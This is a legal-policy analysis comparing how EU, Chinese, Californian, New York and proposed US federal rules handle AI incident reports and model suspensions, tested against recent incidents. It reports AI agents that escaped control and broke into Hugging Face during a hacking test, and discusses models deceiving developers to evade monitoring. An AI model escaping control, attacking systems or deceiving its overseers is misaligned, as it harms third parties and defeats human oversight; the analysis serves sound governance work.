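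For a company with €40 billion of turnover, the maximum fine for breaching the duties on models is 3%, or €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The maximum for breaking one of the bans on uses is 7%, or €2.8 billion. The Act's maximum penalty for selling a chatbot that defrauds vulnerable people is therefore more than twice its maximum for neglecting the risk of biological weapons. Legislators wrote the bans for practices that nobody should engage in, and the duties on models for products that they want companies to sell safely, so they probably didn't intend the fines to rank the harms.

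The powers matter less if the most dangerous models fall outside the Act. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argued in September 2026 that they sometimes do. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Huijts concludes that internal research models and pre-market tests are generally out of scope, so an incident in a closed test environment may not be covered at all. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in a hacking test and didn't depend on selling the model.

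A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even when companies use them only internally. The duty to notify the Commission can also start before release. Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout development and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. But a recital can't override the articles it explains, and the Code can't extend the law because it is voluntary. A company that kept a powerful model to itself and never put it on the EU market would therefore have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply. SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

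### China's five levels

China also grades AI risks without starting from a casualty figure. Its first AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, sorted risks by type, including the use of AI for illegal and criminal activities. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) notes that the framework had no equivalent of the EU's risk levels. A national standards committee adopted version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*.

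Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework introduces five risk levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists deepfakes and the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons among the framework's examples of risk, so the framework covers harms that American law treats separately.

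Fraud would not have a fixed rank under those three factors. One cloned-voice call would presumably rank low, but a capable agent that made millions of them in banking would score higher on all three. Volume therefore matters, unlike under SB 53's single-incident rule. The practical effect depends on later rules, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework as a possible technical reference and a foundation for future policy.

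*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a more recent report, ties the response to the kind of harm. It comes from an international group of experts that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum, which stresses that the report doesn't represent any country's position. The group places misuse and crime among the most pressing current risks and thinks the conditions for a catastrophe are still poorly understood. It recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities and set thresholds before they deploy a model. On that division, most fraud belongs with the frequent harms, and an engineered pandemic with those that are hard to reverse.

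## When incidents must be reported and models can be stopped

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, sets a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for suspending a model. If a frontier model escapes its developer's control, the developer must report the escape to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if nobody is harmed. But the department can suspend the model only if it poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. California and New York require fewer reports, and neither state lets officials stop a model because it is dangerous.

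### What developers must report

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. New York adopted the same list when it amended its law, as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out. A developer must report when:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
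- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk (a test designed to bring out such behaviour doesn't count)

The items on stolen weights and loss of control set a much lower bar than the severity threshold, because one injury is enough, even if it isn't serious. For example, the loss-of-control item would apply if an escaped agent stopped a lift and a passenger broke her wrist. Neither item covers property damage, so neither would apply if the agent wiped $900 million worth of company data and hurt nobody.

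The text of the FRONTIER Act that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published removes the injury condition from both items. If spies copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the federal bill would require a report within days. Under the state laws, the company could wait until someone used the stolen model to hurt a person and the company learned that the injury resulted from the theft. By then the warning would have lost most of its value, which is to help officials protect likely targets.

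The injury condition also weakens the states' most urgent deadline. A developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But an escaped model that is about to disable a hospital's equipment hasn't injured anyone yet. Unless it also deceived its developer, its escape isn't a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. Legislators almost certainly didn't intend this, and most companies would call the police anyway. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 24-hour rule, but it counts the escape itself as an incident.

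| | SB 53 (California) | Amended RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights or loss of control, nobody hurt | No report | No report | Report |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
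| Who can owe a fine for not reporting | Large developers | Large developers | Every frontier developer |

New York's law originally covered more kinds of incidents. The 2025 version required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted on its own without a user's request or somebody used it without authorisation. The incident did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline and replaced the definition of a reportable incident with California's.

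All the deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can lawfully report an incident well after it happens. All three texts also let members of the public file reports, so a victim could alert the authorities before the developer does.

Incident reports can be brief. New York asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The FRONTIER Act asks for much the same, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. After an incident, the Under Secretary could also order one of the largest developers to undergo an extra outside assessment. But the bill includes no power to subpoena records, which the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The public will learn little from New York's reports, because the state exempts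 them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2028.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice beforehand and a chance to fix the problem and argue its case, unless the danger leaves no time.
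2. The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can follow up with a final order, which needs a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days needs a new finding.
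4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks without a court reviewing the order. If the Secretary let the order lapse, the company might never get a ruling on whether it was justified. The Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts, though, which limits the scope for abuse. Anyone who defies an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

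An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend any model that might foreseeably help someone start a pandemic one day. A court would probably require the harm to be fairly near, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. The interpretation determines whether the Secretary can suspend dangerous models in general or only in emergencies.

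The Secretary could also issue a narrower order that switches off one feature or bars certain customers. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it through distillation. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. But it can't recall model files that people have already downloaded or stop a copy that has escaped to someone else's servers. The power is therefore much better suited to a dangerous product than to a model already out of control, although loss of control is one of the dangers it covers.

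The outside bodies that assess the very largest developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Nobody would have that duty for smaller developers. Their incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, who would have to review them but would not have to pass them on to the Secretary. The Secretary would never have to issue an order.

### A halt that has already happened

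The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026).

US export controls have already led to something close to a halt without such a law. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic stopped access to two of its models because of them. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could still use export controls for ordinary trade or security reasons. If its real reason was fear of an imminent catastrophe, it would have to follow the new procedure, and a developer could sue if it didn't. Officials usually have more than one reason, so courts might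 spend a lot of time working out which one counted.

### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

Under Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. The draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, as CNA reports.

The draft uses California's figures and requires the risk to be both foreseeable and imminent. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, which is a shorter list than SB 53's. If a model were helping a group make sarin, the government apparently couldn't get a suspension under the draft, because sarin is a chemical weapon. The draft also wouldn't cover an agent that ran a billion-dollar investment fraud on its owner's instructions, though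 SB 53 lists theft by false pretense.

The draft might reach further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. Anthropic based it on its June framework, which Baker Botts reports would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A company with no sales but a large enough research budget would therefore face the full rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave it in the lowest tier. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today.

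Going to a judge first can be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The bigger difference is that Anthropic's draft requires the government to convince a judge before a model is stopped, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the model first and leaves the developer to convince a judge that the Secretary acted unreasonably. Judges know little about AI models, so under the draft their decisions would probably depend heavily on independent evaluators, who would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

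Anthropic has an obvious interest in its proposal. As the press describes it, the draft would make a repeat of the June suspension much harder, because the Commerce Department administers most export controls. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since a government that can stop a product without publishing its reasons can also stop one for bad reasons. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the worry about political misuse is plausible. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

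### The Senate's duty of care, and other bills

Senators from both parties have been working on a different approach, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators wanted to make companies responsible for designing safe products and to give federal courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The Commerce Secretary might also get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

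A duty of care requires a developer to take the precautions a reasonable company would. It applies all the time, so officials could question a developer long before an emergency, and a court could find it at fault before anyone died. California's SB 1047 would have worked similarly. If the duty covers only "known" risks, as Rozen's title suggests, it has an important weakness, because a company that tests less will know of fewer risks.

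Other House bills use different triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year.

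The American AI Security Act would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine a model before release for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would take 30 days, that it could be extended by another 30, and that release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. President Trump's June 2 order set up only voluntary government access, for up to 30 days.

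A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts loss of control and scheming as "adverse AI incidents". It would also keep an advanced system off the market until its developer showed compliance with a testing program, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Status on December 4, 2026 |
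|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Pending in House committees; rewrite under way |
| AEGIS Act | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk at the same figures, from three sources | Private draft |
| Senate draft | Federal government, with a role for courts | Not settled in public | Apparently not introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | Pending in the House Homeland Security Committee |
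| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, in effect, before release | Dangerous capabilities, with no casualty figure | Pending in House committees |

Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act in the remaining weeks of this Congress, but most of these bills will probably lapse when it ends. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain because of divided government.

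### Recent incidents under these rules

No court or agency has ruled on how the definitions apply to the following events. The results come from reading each text as if it had been in force at the time.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including banks, technology companies and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions. The known harm was stolen information, and nobody reported any deaths.

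Neither state law would have required Anthropic to report the campaign, since nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't have either. Nobody stole Claude's weights, and the model did what its users asked, so Anthropic could argue that it never lost control. The deception item covers a model deceiving its developer, but here the spies deceived the model by pretending to do legitimate security work. The EU's code of practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, would probably have required a report. A halt would have been very unlikely under the federal proposals, because the theft of information from a few organisations is weak evidence of an imminent billion-dollar loss.

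The break-in at Hugging Face gives a different result. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on July 11–13, 2026, and the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents were taking a hacking test that used a model OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face's losses are hard to estimate, but the review by Baker Botts suggests they did not exceed $1 billion.

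SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would probably not have required a report, because the loss of control injured nobody. The deception item might have applied if the agents had tricked OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exception for tests, because it had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the escape would almost certainly have counted as a loss of control. The report would have been due by July 23, and OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. The attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew about it, so a shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, but better monitoring might have.

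A halt would have been possible, because the Secretary of Commerce would have had to show only that the model posed an imminent risk of doing $1 billion of damage, not that the break-in itself had done so. If a model attacks a real company without being told to, that is decent evidence that it might attack a more important one. OpenAI could have replied that it had tightened its controls and that the damage was limited. The Secretary would probably have won under the FRONTIER Act, under which courts defer to the government, but the outcome would have been much less certain before a judge under Anthropic's draft.

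Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill might not have applied to the incident OpenAI disclosed. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

The FRONTIER Act would require a report of the June 2026 access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, if an AI agent entered the portal against its developer's wishes. If a person directed the agent, the case would resemble the espionage campaign, and probably none of the three texts would require a report. Leaked health records would make no difference under the state laws, because a loss of privacy is not a bodily injury. Access to a single portal would also be poor grounds for halting a model.

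| Event | Report under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act | Report under the FRONTIER Act | Halt under the FRONTIER Act or AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No | Probably not | Very unlikely |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Probably not, unless the agents deceived OpenAI | Yes | Possible, and easier under the FRONTIER Act |
| Medicare portal, June 2026, if an agent acted on its own | Not unless it injured someone | Yes | Unlikely |
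| Medicare portal, if a person directed the agent | No | Probably not | Very unlikely |

### Should officials be able to act earlier?

The main objection to the FRONTIER Act's design is that officials might receive dozens of reports about escaped models and still have no power to intervene until one of those models threatened a disaster.

The emergency power depends on future harm, so a small incident can justify a halt if the harm could grow. If an escaped agent steals $300 million, for example, the theft is below the threshold, but it is good evidence that the agent could steal far more next week. Small incidents can't justify a halt when the harm has a natural limit or consists of many separate losses. Suppose a company's agent keeps defrauding pensioners against its developer's wishes, taking $10,000 from each and $400 million a month in total. The developer would have to report the loss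 of control, but if each theft counts as a separate incident, the Secretary could never use the emergency power, however long the fraud continued.

A fixed damage figure also fits badly with an order that can be narrow. A restriction is worth imposing when

p × H > C

where p is the chance of the harm that the restriction would prevent, H is the size of that harm and C is the cost of the restriction. Suppose that switching off one feature for a month costs $5 million and avoids a 50% chance of a $100 million theft. The benefit is $50 million, ten times the cost, but the bill doesn't allow it because $100 million is too little. A full suspension that costs $3 billion and avoids a 1% chance of a $2 billion attack has a benefit of $20 million. The bill might allow that one, if a 1% risk is material and the attack is near enough. The Secretary could decline to act, but nothing in the emergency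 section requires a comparison of costs and benefits.

The bill contains some weaker tools. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the Attorney General could ask a court to make a large developer follow its own framework. For example, if a company had promised to pause a model until it met a security standard, a court could hold it to that promise. This would work below $1 billion, but only for promises the company had already made or requirements already set by regulation.

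One reply to the objection is that other laws still cover smaller harms. New York's law preserves existing rights and remedies, and the FRONTIER Act preserves general state laws, including criminal and consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission could probably still ask a court to stop a product that was defrauding consumers, because its case would rest on the fraud, not on an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft might prevent this if its ban on other agencies is as broad as the press reports.

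Some lawmakers want to strengthen liability as well. Hawley has proposed making companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat released a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but lawsuits take years, which is too slow to stop an agent that is emptying bank accounts.

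The other reply is that the figures match California's, so companies would have to work with only one definition of a catastrophe. That convenience doesn't show that the figure suits a shutdown. California uses it to decide which risks a company must plan for, where a mistake creates some paperwork. A mistaken shutdown could cost a company billions and cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. It would make sense to have a low threshold for reports, a higher one for narrow restrictions and the highest for a full suspension. The FRONTIER Act sets a low threshold for reports and a high one for a full suspension, but it uses the suspension threshold for narrow restrictions too.

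Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If the threshold for the emergency power stays the same, officials would learn about more incidents but could not act on any more of them.
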